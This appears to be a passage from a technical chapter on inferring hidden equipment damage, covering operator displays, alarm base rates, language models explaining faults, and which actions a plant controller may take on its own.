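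The ratio is high in large part because the ranking method is a weak baseline. Waiting for two matching labels takes no planning and scores 8.7 points more. Compared with that rule, planning gains about 12 points, roughly twice the gain from perfect classification. The belief-based rule also benefited from using the probabilities that generated the simulated faults and labels, so its score includes no penalty for model error. Unnecessary corrections lowered the score but never harmed the twin, and every correction took effect immediately.

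Some of the secondary figures are unreliable. The share of time that the ranking method keeps the twin normal is given as 81% in one place and 93% to 94% in another. The rule that never corrects anything is listed with a 100% error rate, even though doing nothing is right whenever the twin is normal. The order of the scores is more believable, because it mostly stayed the same under large changes to the assumed rewards and repair rates.

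### When the answer should be "cannot tell"

Sometimes the correct output is no estimate. For the pump, the software should decline to give one in any of these situations:

- The reading is improbable for every damage state on the list.
- The flow, load or water temperature is outside the range of the calibration records.
- Two explanations remain about equally likely and call for different actions.
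- The heat balance or another physical cross-check has failed.

One of the methods that Lawal and colleagues tested can decline by itself. It is a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to past cases resembling the new one, and it returns an infinite range when too few of them do. The *effective sample size* measures how many cases really count:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

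where *w_j* is the weight of past case *j*. If one of 100 cases has a weight of 50 and the others 1 each, the effective sample is between eight and nine cases.

In the unfamiliar conditions, this method withheld its range in 85% of cases on average. The ranges it did give were usually right, but it gave them for only 3% of the older concrete samples, and a third of those were wrong. It can also barely detect changes that leave the sensor readings looking familiar. On engines with the additional fault, it gave a range 63% of the time. Those ranges contained the true value in 97% of cases, but the method did not guarantee this.

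To test whether the software declines to answer when it should, the analyst removes one kind of damage from the training and calibration records and then presents it to the software. The analyst counts how often the software declines on the unfamiliar damage, how often it is right when it answers anyway, and how often it declines on ordinary cases. The last count is needed because software that never answered would otherwise get a perfect score. Each refusal also passes work to someone else, so Lawal and colleagues want designers to provide a definite next step, such as a cautious default, a new measurement or a human review. Separate tests are needed for how the screen shows the refusal and what operators do with it in a drill.

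The cooling pump can be tested with a real but harmless fault. Someone slightly opens the bypass valve on a pump that maintenance has just found sound. The original sensors cannot distinguish this from a worn impeller, so the software should report that water is returning to the inlet by an unknown route. If it reports "80% worn", it has failed the test, even if wear is the usual reason for a rising speed.

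## Showing the estimate to the operator

The operator sees only what the designers put on the screen, not the controller's belief about the damage or the tests behind it. Even a well-calibrated estimate is of little use to someone who can't tell which readings support it, how urgent the problem is or what to check first.

### What a damage report contains

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, based their display on the mistakes operators can make. An operator may take a faulty sensor for a real change in the plant, so the screen includes a check of the signals. Because different faults have overlapping symptoms, it shows several possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level and the readings that support it. It also shows the time left before the plant shuts down automatically, since operators can misjudge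 this.

Their categories do not include the age of the data or a check that would show whether the damage is real. A report of hidden damage needs both, and it should also list what no sensor measures.

Suppose that after six months the cooling pump has to run at 91% of full speed to deliver the flow it delivered at 80% when new. A usable message might look like this:

| Part of the message | Content |
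|---|---|
| Leading explanation | Impeller worn (60%) or near failure (5%) |
| Rival explanations | Bypass valve leaking (28%), flow meter reading low (2%), something not on the list (5%) |
| Size of the damage | If the impeller is the cause, the pump has lost 10% to 14% of its capacity (95% range) |
| Readings for | Speed command up from 80% to 91% at the same flow and river level |
| Readings against | Vibration normal, although sand wear often raises it |
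| Not measured | Impeller gap, position of the bypass valve |
| Age of the data | Speed, flow and vibration: 1 minute. Flow meter calibration: 11 months. Last inspection inside the pump: 6 months |
| Time to decide | 3 days, or at once if the speed command passes 95% or the bearing temperature rises |
| Check that would settle it | Clamp a portable flow meter to the outlet pipe. About 300 litres per second points to the impeller, about 340 to the bypass valve |

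The analyst has to set the 5% for "something not on the list" using judgement, not Bayes' rule. Engineers also have to set the three-day limit in advance, based on the consequences of waiting.

A red light marked "pump" that came on when the speed passed 90% would attract attention faster than the message, but the operator would learn only that something had crossed a limit. With only that information, the operator might stop the pump to save the impeller when the real cause was a leaking valve. The light is still useful as a signal to read the message.

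Cho and Lee's first view shows only the most likely diagnosis, in a yellow panel that the operator selects to see the alternatives. This reduces clutter, but a hurried operator may never open the alternatives. For the pump, a 28% chance of a leaking valve is too high to hide behind an extra step. Their paper covers only the design of the screen, so it offers no evidence that the screen helps operators diagnose faults better.

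Another approach is to organise the screen around possible actions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, a tool used in a power transmission company's control room. It presents evidence for and against several options instead of giving one recommendation to accept or reject. For the pump, the options might be to keep it running, reduce its speed or send someone with the portable meter.

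### What the light at Three Mile Island showed

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, a light in the control room added to the operators' confusion. It showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

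The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. However, the light showed the command sent to the valve, and a valve can stay open after receiving a command to close.

The Commission also found that the operators had received no specific training in the dangers of *saturation*, when the cooling water reaches its boiling point and begins to turn to steam. A correct light would have shown that the valve was open, but the operators would still have needed to understand how losing water was affecting the reactor core.

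The power station's standby valve could mislead its operator in the same way. A light wired to the "open" button shows only that someone pressed the button. A switch on the valve's stem shows that the stem has moved, but the stem may have broken off the part that blocks the pipe. A flow meter beyond the valve shows whether water is coming through, which is what the operator needs to know.

The pump message also relies on a command, using the speed command as evidence of wear, so the screen should show the measured speed beside it. If the motor runs slower than the controller has ordered, the flow falls short, the controller raises the command, and a fault in the motor's drive looks like a worn impeller. Operators therefore need to distinguish at a glance between what the controller has ordered, what a sensor has measured and what the software has inferred.

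### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one check in 10,000 finds the equipment damaged. The alarm detects 99% of the damaged cases and goes off by mistake in 1% of the undamaged ones. In a million checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Undamaged | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about one in a hundred. In general,

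$$P(\text{damage}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

where *d* is the share of damaged cases the alarm detects, *p* is the share of checks with damage and *f* is the share of undamaged cases that set off the alarm.

An operator who has just heard the alarm needs to know that the chance of damage is about 1%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate, because it gives the right answer in 990,000 of the million checks, but that is the wrong figure to show the operator at that point.

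Detecting every damaged case would hardly help, because only one alarm in 101 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to 9%. If a second check had the same error rates but independent errors, the probability of damage after both raised an alarm would be just under 50%. As with the repeated vibration readings, the second check adds much less if both checks use the same faulty sensor.

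If the system checks once an hour, 10,000 checks take about fourteen months. In that time the operator would hear roughly one real alarm and a hundred false ones, or about one alarm every four days. An operator who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time but would miss the damage. Investigating each alarm for half an hour would take about 50 hours for every real case.

People respond in both of these ways. Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* describes how operators lose trust in alarms that are often false. Some then ignore the alarms, which is unsafe. Others cross-check every alarm when they have the information to do so, which takes time from their other work. The operators who explained away leak alarms at Marshall had also experienced alarms without leaks.

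However, reducing false alarms is not always better if it leads to more misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for aircraft on a collision course, with the help of an alert. As the alert gave more false warnings, the pilots complied with it less but did better on the tracking task. The paper concludes that some extra false alarms are justified because alerts that miss conflicts appear harmful. A likely reason is that pilots who can't rely on an alert to catch every conflict have to keep watching for conflicts instead of concentrating on flying.

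### Alarms that state their own likelihood

A *likelihood alarm* has three or more levels, including normal, each for a different probability that something is wrong. Suppose the alarm in the example turns red for strong signals and amber for weaker ones, and that 80 of the 99 real alarms are red but only 500 of the false ones:

| Level | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
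| Red | 80 | 500 | 1 in 7 |
| Amber | 19 | 9,499 | 1 in 500 |

The total number of alarms is the same, but the operator can investigate the 580 red ones first and leave most amber ones for the analyst. However, almost a fifth of the damage the system detects is flagged by amber alarms, which people will be slower to investigate.

Experiments on such alarms have produced conflicting results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that earlier research found three-stage alarms could reduce the performance problems of ordinary on-off alarms. The extra information can guide people's responses and make their decisions more accurate. But the student pilots got no more benefit from a three-level alert than from a two-level one.

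The difference may be due to the task. An extra alarm level is useful mainly to someone who can choose between acting, checking and waiting. The pump's operator usually has that choice, but a pilot may have only seconds to avoid another aircraft. More levels will not necessarily help, because people may treat a four-level alarm as an on-off alarm, responding one way to the two lower levels and another way to the two upper levels.

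### Probabilities, ranges and pictures

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the pump operator's task. Participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with the help of a software assistant called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed reasons. Both sessions included fairly clear cases and uncertain ones.

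Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the numbers with reasons especially helped them in those cases. The experiment does not show whether the numbers or the reasons helped, because participants always got both.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) tested the effect of format alone by comparing decimal numbers with traffic lights. Its 104 participants, many of them psychology students, had to choose the right reply to customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. Software ranked eight replies for each of the ten emails and put the correct reply second for two of them.

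| Email with a wrong first suggestion | Numbers for the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The lights lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points on the sixth email and raised it by 22 on the ninth. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the correct reply to the sixth, while two yellow lights made them compare the replies to the ninth. The emails also differed in difficulty, and each comparison rests on one email. Still, if the pump's screen showed every explanation below 30% in red, the operator might rule out the leaking valve at 28%.

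Displayed certainty can also affect how confident people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the system's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference was statistically clear (a partial eta squared of 0.12, usually considered a medium effect) but was less than 0.4 of a point. Explanations made no difference to confidence. People were almost as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

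Some experiments found better decisions as well as changes in confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people shown the system's confidence followed the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed reasoning did not immediately change how much they relied on it. In breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that when the system displayed low confidence, people trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to reach a diagnosis. The paper cites similar evidence from aviation, where pilots who saw continuous updates of a system's confidence were less likely to follow it blindly.

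Each of these benefits requires accurate confidence figures. If the pump's software shows a 5% chance of near failure when the real chance is 30%, a clear display makes the operator more likely to make the wrong decision.

Explanations have a poorer record when people cannot check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI system's answer first and its explanation afterwards. They were right 49.8% of the time with the answer alone and 48.8% of the time after seeing the explanation, although their confidence rose. They knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by simply accepting its answers. The reported statistics suggest that the study had only 27 participants.

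An explanation may work better if it points people to something they can inspect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study of factory inspectors who saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that marked where the software suspected a defect. With the heatmaps, the inspectors found 93% of the defects instead of 82%, without working more slowly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and sound products, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures imply that they rejected under 1% of sound products, down from about 5%.

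The pump's operator can't see the impeller, so they couldn't check a heatmap of its estimated wear. A graph of the speed command over six months, next to the one expected from an undamaged pump, would let them check the software's main evidence of wear.

Another option is to show the forecast as frequencies. A *quantile dotplot* of when a pump will fail might have twenty dots, each marking an equally likely failure date. If two of them fall before the planned shutdown, the operator can see a 10% chance that the pump will fail first. The best-known evidence that such plots improve decisions is an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018) on bus arrival times. Unlike bus passengers, who soon learn whether a forecast was right, pump operators rarely find out.

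Psychologists have also recommended stating frequencies in words, such as "10 of 100 pumps like this one", because many people misread percentages. Markus and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive. They also note that some critics find error bars, the usual way to draw a range, too complex. Writing the pump's lost capacity as "10% to 14%" is probably enough, provided the screen also shows that the range applies only if the impeller is the cause.

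### Does more detail overload people?

One objection to the pump message is that nobody can read nine rows in an emergency. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* addresses this problem with a design for people who supervise several unmanned ships from shore. When a ship needs help, a window opens with only the information relevant to that problem. A timer counts down to a stated action that the ship will take unless the operator chooses another.

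Porathe intends the window for decisions that allow one to ten minutes, and would leave split-second decisions to the automatic system. He also points out that when a screen selects information for the operator, a wrong diagnosis by the software will lead it to select the wrong information, and the operator will lose time. Nobody had tried the concept on ship operators when he published it in 2021.

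Experiments that measured workload give the objection limited support. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022), participants handling simulated spacecraft faults had an average workload score of about 46 with the assistant and 66 without it. Help with a diagnosis can therefore save more effort than reading it takes. The experiment compared the assistant only with having no assistant, so it does not show how much detail the help should include. Markus and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between numbers and traffic lights, though the average was slightly lower with numbers (27 against 32 out of 100).

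Time may be a bigger problem than workload. The longer diagnosis times in the breast cancer experiment are acceptable, even desirable, when a doctor has good reason to doubt the software. A similar delay would be dangerous if the cooling pump had only minutes left.

Training also affects how much people can absorb. Results with Daphne differed between laboratory participants and trained professionals. Daniel Selva, one of its developers, told Texas A&M Engineering that experience probably explained part of the difference, since the professionals had more time with the assistant and more faults to practise on. Operators may also find a message easier to read once they have seen its layout many times.

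For the pump, the first line could therefore give the likely cause, the main alternative and the time available, and the next line could give the check to carry out. The display can show the remaining rows when the operator asks for them. If the pump could fail before the operator has time to read those two lines, the protection system has to act without waiting for a decision.

### Language models that explain faults

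A *language model*, the kind of software behind chat assistants, can turn readings and estimates into sentences and answer an operator's questions about them. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in which a diagnostic tool identifies the fault and a language model explains the diagnosis.

A language model can also interpret the readings. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a model received 31 measurements from a laboratory installation during a start-up. It attributed the lack of power to a fully inserted control rod rather than broken equipment, flagged impossible readings such as negative flow, and recommended moving in steps of 5% with pauses of 30 seconds. The paper concludes that language models can improve operators' decisions, but correct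 advice in a test scenario is weaker evidence for this than a comparison of operators with and without the model would be.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting factory data to 134 industrial decision-makers. Each person completed three tasks of increasing complexity, using either a chat assistant based on a language model or a conventional dashboard of charts and tables. The chat users reported less mental workload overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chat assistant as the only basis for later decisions.

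Figliè and colleagues recommend combining charts with conversation, because a chart stays on the screen while the user compares figures, whereas a conversation presents the figures one answer at a time. Diagnosing the pump is more like their harder tasks, since the operator has to weigh several readings against several possible causes.

A language model may also make a good diagnosis worse. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant that was either normal or had one of five faults. The models diagnosed each run first from a summary of the readings, then again with the answer from a fairly simple statistical classifier trained on the same plant.

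| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the specialist's answer | 77.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% |
| The same, with the model's own earlier answer added | 72.2% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two separate answers | 92.8% |

Seeing the specialist's answer raised the language models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, but the combination was 5.9 points less accurate than the specialist alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0), mainly because the models often didn't accept corrections. When the specialist was right and the model had been wrong, the final answer was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. Models that had been right ended up wrong in only 15 of the 99 cases where the specialist was wrong.

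The instruction to weigh both sources reduced the second kind of error but increased the first. Models also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted none of the corrections. Operators who see only a fluent explanation cannot tell whether it came from a model that tends to defer to the specialist or one that tends to keep its own answer.

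One of the seven models did match the specialist. Kim deliberately chose a specialist that made enough errors to study disagreements, so the size of the loss may differ in a real plant. More computing effort raised the accuracy of four models by 5.2 points when they worked alone, but by only 2.2 points when they had the specialist's answer, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

In another of Kim's tests, the models diagnosed bearing damage from vibration data. When the data included the frequencies at which each type of damage should appear, the models were on average about 25 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after receiving wrong advice. Merely regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem had no such benefit.

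Kim recommends comparing a language model's diagnoses with those of the specialist tool alone before placing the model above it. Operators' opinions cannot replace that comparison. *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, for example, examines how well people feel they understand a language model's explanations and how much they trust them, but people can trust a wrong explanation. The pump's screen should keep showing the estimator's own probabilities beside the language model's text so that the operator can see when the two disagree.

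## Deciding what the controller may do on its own

The pump's operator had three days to respond to the message about the rising speed command. Some other damage leaves only seconds, too little time for an operator to act on even a clear message. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which actions the controller may take by itself, which the protection system handles, and which need the operator's approval.

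The people responsible for a controller should decide separately for each action whether the controller may take it on its own, because its actions can have very different consequences. For example, slowing a power station's cooling pump by 2% is a minor adjustment, but stopping the pump may mean shutting down the station.

### Four questions about each action

Four questions are enough to assign most actions:

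1. How quickly can the damage become a failure?
2. Can someone undo the action?
3. What does the action cost if there was no damage?
4. Does the plant have a safe stopped state?

The answer to the first is a comparison of times. Human approval is possible only if

$$T_{\text{failure}}>T_{\text{notice}}+T_{\text{diagnose}}+T_{\text{act}}$$

where *T*_failure is the time from the first usable warning to the failure, and the other terms are the times a person needs. At night, the pump's operator might take 10 minutes to notice a message, 30 to diagnose the fault and 20 to start a spare pump, or an hour in all. The time to failure should be a cautious estimate. If the worn pump will last three weeks on average but has a 5% chance of failing within two days, the operator has two days.

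The second and third questions are about limiting the harm from acting on a wrong estimate. In the earlier example, the operator heard a false alarm about every four days. If the controller slowed the pump slightly each time, it would do little harm, since the operator could restore the speed within minutes. If it stopped the plant instead, it would cause about 90 needless shutdowns a year.

Stopping a train is a sensible response to doubt because a stationary train is usually safe, but a cooling pump has no comparable safe state while the equipment it cools is still hot.

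| Situation | Who should act |
|---|---|
| Failure within seconds, and stopping is safe | The protection system, at a fixed limit |
| The action is small, reversible and cheap | The controller, which then informs the operator |
| Failure takes days, and the action is costly or permanent | The operator, after a check |
| Failure within seconds, and stopping is dangerous | An automatic switch to backup equipment |

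If the last situation applies and there is no backup, changing who has authority won't help. The owner has to add equipment or reduce the load.

When the operator has only minutes to respond, the controller can propose an action and carry it out if nobody answers in time. The default must be safe when the operator is absent, and it may be to keep running.

### A pipeline, a hospital and a reactor

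| | Oil pipeline: suspected rupture | Hospital: loss of mains power | Reactor: falling coolant flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | None, since oil is already escaping | Seconds to minutes, while batteries last | Seconds to minutes at full power |
| Undoing the action | Restarting takes hours | Returning to mains is quick | Restarting may take a day or more |
| Cost if needless | Lost deliveries | A little fuel and wear | Lost electricity |
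| Safe stopped state | Yes, after an orderly stop | No | Only while cooling continues |
| First action | Controller stops the pumps if the evidence is strong | Automatic start of the generator | Protection system stops the reactor and starts backup cooling |

On the pipeline, the way the controller stops the flow matters as much as its authority to do so. Closing a valve suddenly raises the pressure by about

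$$\Delta p=\rho\,c\,\Delta v$$

Here *ρ* is the density of the oil, *c* the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe, and Δ*v* the change in flow speed. Oil with a density of 850 kilograms per cubic metre, moving at 1.5 metres per second, would produce a surge of about 13 bar if the wave travelled at 1,000 metres per second. If corrosion has thinned the wall, the surge from a false alarm could rupture the pipe. The automatic sequence should therefore stop the pumps first and close the valves slowly.

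Slow corrosion calls for a different action, lowering the pressure. A 20% reduction lowers the resulting stress in the pipe wall by 20%, and someone can raise the pressure again later. The controller could make small reductions itself, since the operator and the maintenance engineer have time to decide on larger ones.

In the hospital, the controller can start the generator without approval. If the generator's bearing overheats on an ordinary day, the protection system should stop the generator to save it. During a power cut, however, stopping it would immediately cause the loss of power that the damage only threatens to cause. Engineers therefore often disable some of a standby generator's protective stops in an emergency, but keep those for faults such as overspeed that could destroy it within moments. The controller can disconnect the laundry to reduce the load, but staff who know the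 patients should decide whether to cut power to a ward.

Reactor cooling involves a similar conflict, because a device that stops a cooling pump to protect its bearing could endanger the fuel if no other pump is running. After the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay still produces heat equal to 6% to 7% of full power at first, and less than 1% a day later, so an automatic shutdown is safe only if the coolant keeps moving. If the software only estimates that the pump is worn, the operator usually has time to approve a reduction in reactor power.

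### Control that takes wear into account

A controller can also slow the damage long before any limit is near. An ordinary controller tries only to keep the output close to its set value. A wear-aware controller gives some weight to the damage it expects to cause:

$$J=\sum_k\left[(r_k-y_k)^2+\lambda\,d_k\right]$$

The controller chooses the commands that make *J* smallest. At each step *k*, *r* is the set value, *y* is the output and *d* is the estimated damage added. When *λ* is zero, damage does not affect the choice. As *λ* rises, the controller lets the output move further from the set value to reduce damage. On the cooling pump, it might let the flow dip for a minute after a change in demand instead of running the impeller at high speed.

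Asok Ray and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s as *damage-mitigating control*, and published two founding papers in 1994. Zhang, Ray and Phoha tested it in *Hybrid life-extending control of mechanical systems* (2000), using a laboratory rig with three masses joined by beams and shaken by two motors. The controller had to make one mass follow a square-wave signal while fatigue slowly cracked an aluminium beam elsewhere in the rig. No sensor measured the stress at the crack; the software calculated it to within 5% from the movements of the three masses.

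The damage-mitigating controller made the beam's fatigue life about 20 times longer than a conventional controller did, and the mass followed its signal almost as well. A gain this large was possible because the experimenters had chosen a signal that set off a resonance, which caused most of the damage but contributed little to the task. The rig's two motors gave the controller enough freedom to suppress the resonance and still move the mass correctly.

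The rig also had a supervisor, a program that lowered the required performance when the estimated damage grew too fast and raised it when the damage grew slowly enough to allow it. Adjusting in small fixed steps made the response slow, and steps ten times larger made the damage rate swing above and below its target. Doubling or halving the steps as needed removed the swings but made the response somewhat sluggish.

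Caplin, Ray and Joshi (2001), in *Damage-Mitigating Control of Aircraft for Enhanced Structural Durability*, applied the method to a simulated fighter aircraft turning hard right and then left. One controller increased the fatigue life of the wings by 40% with no apparent loss of performance. Another doubled it but let the aircraft slip sideways noticeably more. All the benefit came from roll control, for which the aircraft had two sets of movable surfaces. The method achieved nothing significant in pitch control, where only one command was available.

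The simulation also showed a weakness in simple load limits, such as the F-16's cap on acceleration. A single overload can slow a crack's later growth, so reducing the highest stress does not always reduce the damage. Caplin and colleagues conclude that reliably designing such a controller requires an adequate model of crack growth.

#### The actuator and its pump

The electro-hydrostatic actuator, whose internal leakage Käki and colleagues estimated with an extended Kalman filter, is a more recent example. Their controller predicts the movement of the piston over the next 40 time steps and penalises both position error and pump speed. The penalty on speed grows when the pump seems unlikely to last through its mission:

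$$\delta=\frac{T_{\text{req}}-\text{RUL}}{T_{\text{req}}}$$

*T*_req is the time the pump still has to last, RUL is its estimated remaining useful life, and the software keeps *δ* between 0 and 1. If the pump has to last another 100 hours and the estimate is 60, *δ* is 0.4. The controller multiplies *δ* by the weight on position error to get the weight on speed, which it keeps within set bounds.

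In a simulation with greatly accelerated wear, the pump failed after 1,292 seconds under a conventional controller and 1,327 seconds under the wear-aware one. This 2.75% gain came with slightly looser control of the piston, mostly near the end. The gain is small partly because the pump must turn to move the piston, so most of the motion that causes wear is also useful, unlike the resonance on the rig.

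Käki and colleagues think slower, more realistic wear might allow a larger gain, but say experiments would have to confirm this. If the actuator steers a vehicle and responds less sharply, the driver may turn the wheel further, making the pump work harder again and cancelling the benefit. Käki and colleagues recommend limits on the position error, full performance during demanding manoeuvres and a conventional controller as a fallback.

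#### The simulated reactor

Lim and colleagues gave a software supervisor control over the power and pump maintenance of their simulated 280-megawatt reactor. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error. Once a month, it sets a target power for every hour of the next month and decides whether to shut the plant for work on the pumps. Its goal is to supply the power requested for the grid while limiting wear.

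A separate program, a *reference governor*, checks each target before it reaches the plant. It uses a fast model of the reactor to predict the response, and lowers the target if the predicted response violates any of three limits. The limits are two minimum coolant flows and a maximum temperature of 890 kelvin at the outlet of a heat exchanger. The plant also has to stay between 50% and 100% of full power. The supervisor cannot change these limits.

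The plant began a simulated year with two partly worn pumps, and the supervisor shut it down after one month to service both. In March and April, the governor held the power below the supervisor's target. On the first day, the pumps wore fastest while the reactor was changing power, so smoother schedules might reduce the wear.

However, Lim and colleagues do not report how much wear the supervisor saved compared with an ordinary controller. They also set the pumps' wear rates in advance, so the twin did not have to infer them. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together in a simulation, but it does not show that a real reactor's pumps would last longer.

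The method in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also chooses a machine's load and maintenance together. It keeps a probability distribution over hidden wear and learns from sensor records how fast the machine deteriorates under each load. It assumes that maintenance takes one production cycle and makes the component as good as new. Neither assumption is safe for the cooling pump, because a crew has to open it and may reassemble it badly.

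### How optimisation exploits estimation errors

An estimator can be right on average and still mislead a controller that uses it to choose. Suppose the controller compares several speed schedules for the cooling pump. Each would really cost 2.0% of the pump's capacity a month, but the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The controller picks the schedule with the lowest estimate:

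| Schedules compared | Average estimate for the chosen schedule | True wear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.54% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.25% | 2.0% |

The chosen schedule looks better than it is because the controller selects for favorable predictions, and part of what makes a prediction favorable is error. A wider search increases the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. A calibration test on randomly picked schedules would not reveal this gap, so the analyst has to compare predictions with outcomes for the schedules the controller actually chose.

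Errors in a wear model are usually systematic, so the controller can repeat the same mistake every day. For example, the actuator's formula for remaining life divides by pump speed, so the predicted life approaches infinity as the speed approaches zero. Käki and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. But many pumps need a minimum speed to maintain the oil film that separates their moving parts. A controller that simply maximised predicted life could slow such a pump until metal rubbed on metal, while the predicted life kept rising.

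The reactor simulation produced a related failure. The governor lowers the power only enough to keep the predicted temperature within the limit, which often leaves the plant right at that limit. If the model then underestimates the temperature, the plant exceeds the limit, whereas an overestimate only wastes some power. The model slightly underestimated the temperature during changes of power, and the plant exceeded 890 kelvin although the governor had intervened.

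The problem grew worse when Lim and colleagues simulated a steam generator failure that returned hotter coolant to the heat exchanger. The digital twin at first read only the reactor's power, which the plant's controllers held steady, masking the failure completely. After the researchers added the secondary pump's flow as an input and retrained the model, the twin followed the change, but the temperature still exceeded its limit several times.

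One proposal is a buffer below the limit. Its size should depend on the model's errors during power changes, when the violations occurred. The model's average error over a year was below 1%, but that average doesn't show how large the errors were during those changes.

#### Limits, separate instruments and inspections

A hard limit works best when it applies to a measured quantity and is enforced outside the optimising program. The reactor's governor is separate from the supervisor but relies on a model for its predictions. A thermometer wired to the protection system would add a barrier unaffected by the model's errors, though it would act only once the coolant was already too hot.

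Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, make a general case for this separation. Learned software may propose actions, but fixed rules can block them, and the final decision depends on a validated physical model. They argue that a learned model's confidence estimate cannot serve as the safety check, because the model can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. Their employer sells such a system, and they say parts of its application to reactors still need research. The argument is sound and predates their product. They trace it to the *Simplex* architecture of 2001, in which a simple, verified controller takes over whenever a more capable but unverified one nears the limits of safe operation.

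Limits cannot cover damage that nothing measures, such as the pump's widening gap. The analyst needs an instrument whose readings the controller does not use to check for such damage, such as the extra flow meter at the pump's outlet. The meter is no longer an independent check if the controller starts optimising its reading too.

Periodic inspection is the last remedy, and the controller should not have sole control of its timing. Inspections on a fixed calendar, like the random ones in the calibration check, can catch pumps whose wear the controller underestimates. The monthly run at full speed serves a similar purpose, since a controller that always runs the pump gently may avoid the conditions that would reveal the wear.

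### Cutting power before anyone confirms the fault

Power lines in wildfire-prone areas show how far automatic action can go on weak evidence. When a branch touches a line, ordinary protection often waits briefly so that a fuse near the fault can disconnect only the affected part. If a larger switch opens instead, it may close again automatically after a few seconds, because many faults are temporary. In dry, windy weather, the line can spark both during the wait and when the switch closes again.

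With *fast-trip* settings, the switch opens within a fraction of a second after an abnormal current and does not close again automatically. A crew then patrols the line for damage before anyone restores the power. At the same current and voltage, the energy released at a fault is proportional to the fault's duration, so cutting the power after 0.1 seconds instead of 1 second reduces that energy by 90%.

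The faster switch causes more and longer outages. Suppose a fuse would have cut off 50 homes for two hours, but the faster switch cuts off 1,000 homes during a four-hour patrol. The fault then causes 4,000 home-hours of lost power instead of 100. If a line has twenty such faults in a season and one of them would have started a fire, the utility prevents that fire but adds 78,000 home-hours of lost power. Some of the people in those homes may depend on electric medical equipment, or on electric pumps for water to fight a fire.

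SDG&E's system for falling lines acts only when voltage readings indicate a broken wire, whereas fast-trip settings respond to faults in general. Fast-trip settings can therefore prevent fires that do not begin with a broken wire, but they also shut off power for many harmless contacts. Using them only on dry or windy days would avoid some of the needless outages.

The four questions explain why the authority differs between the two actions. Cutting the power should be automatic because, as with falling lines, nobody could react in time. Restoring it could create new sparks, and waiting is usually safe for the line, so people should restore it after a patrol has inspected the line. An outage is not a safe state for customers, though, so the utility has to arrange backup power for those who cannot wait for the patrol.

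### Laws, standards and oversight modes

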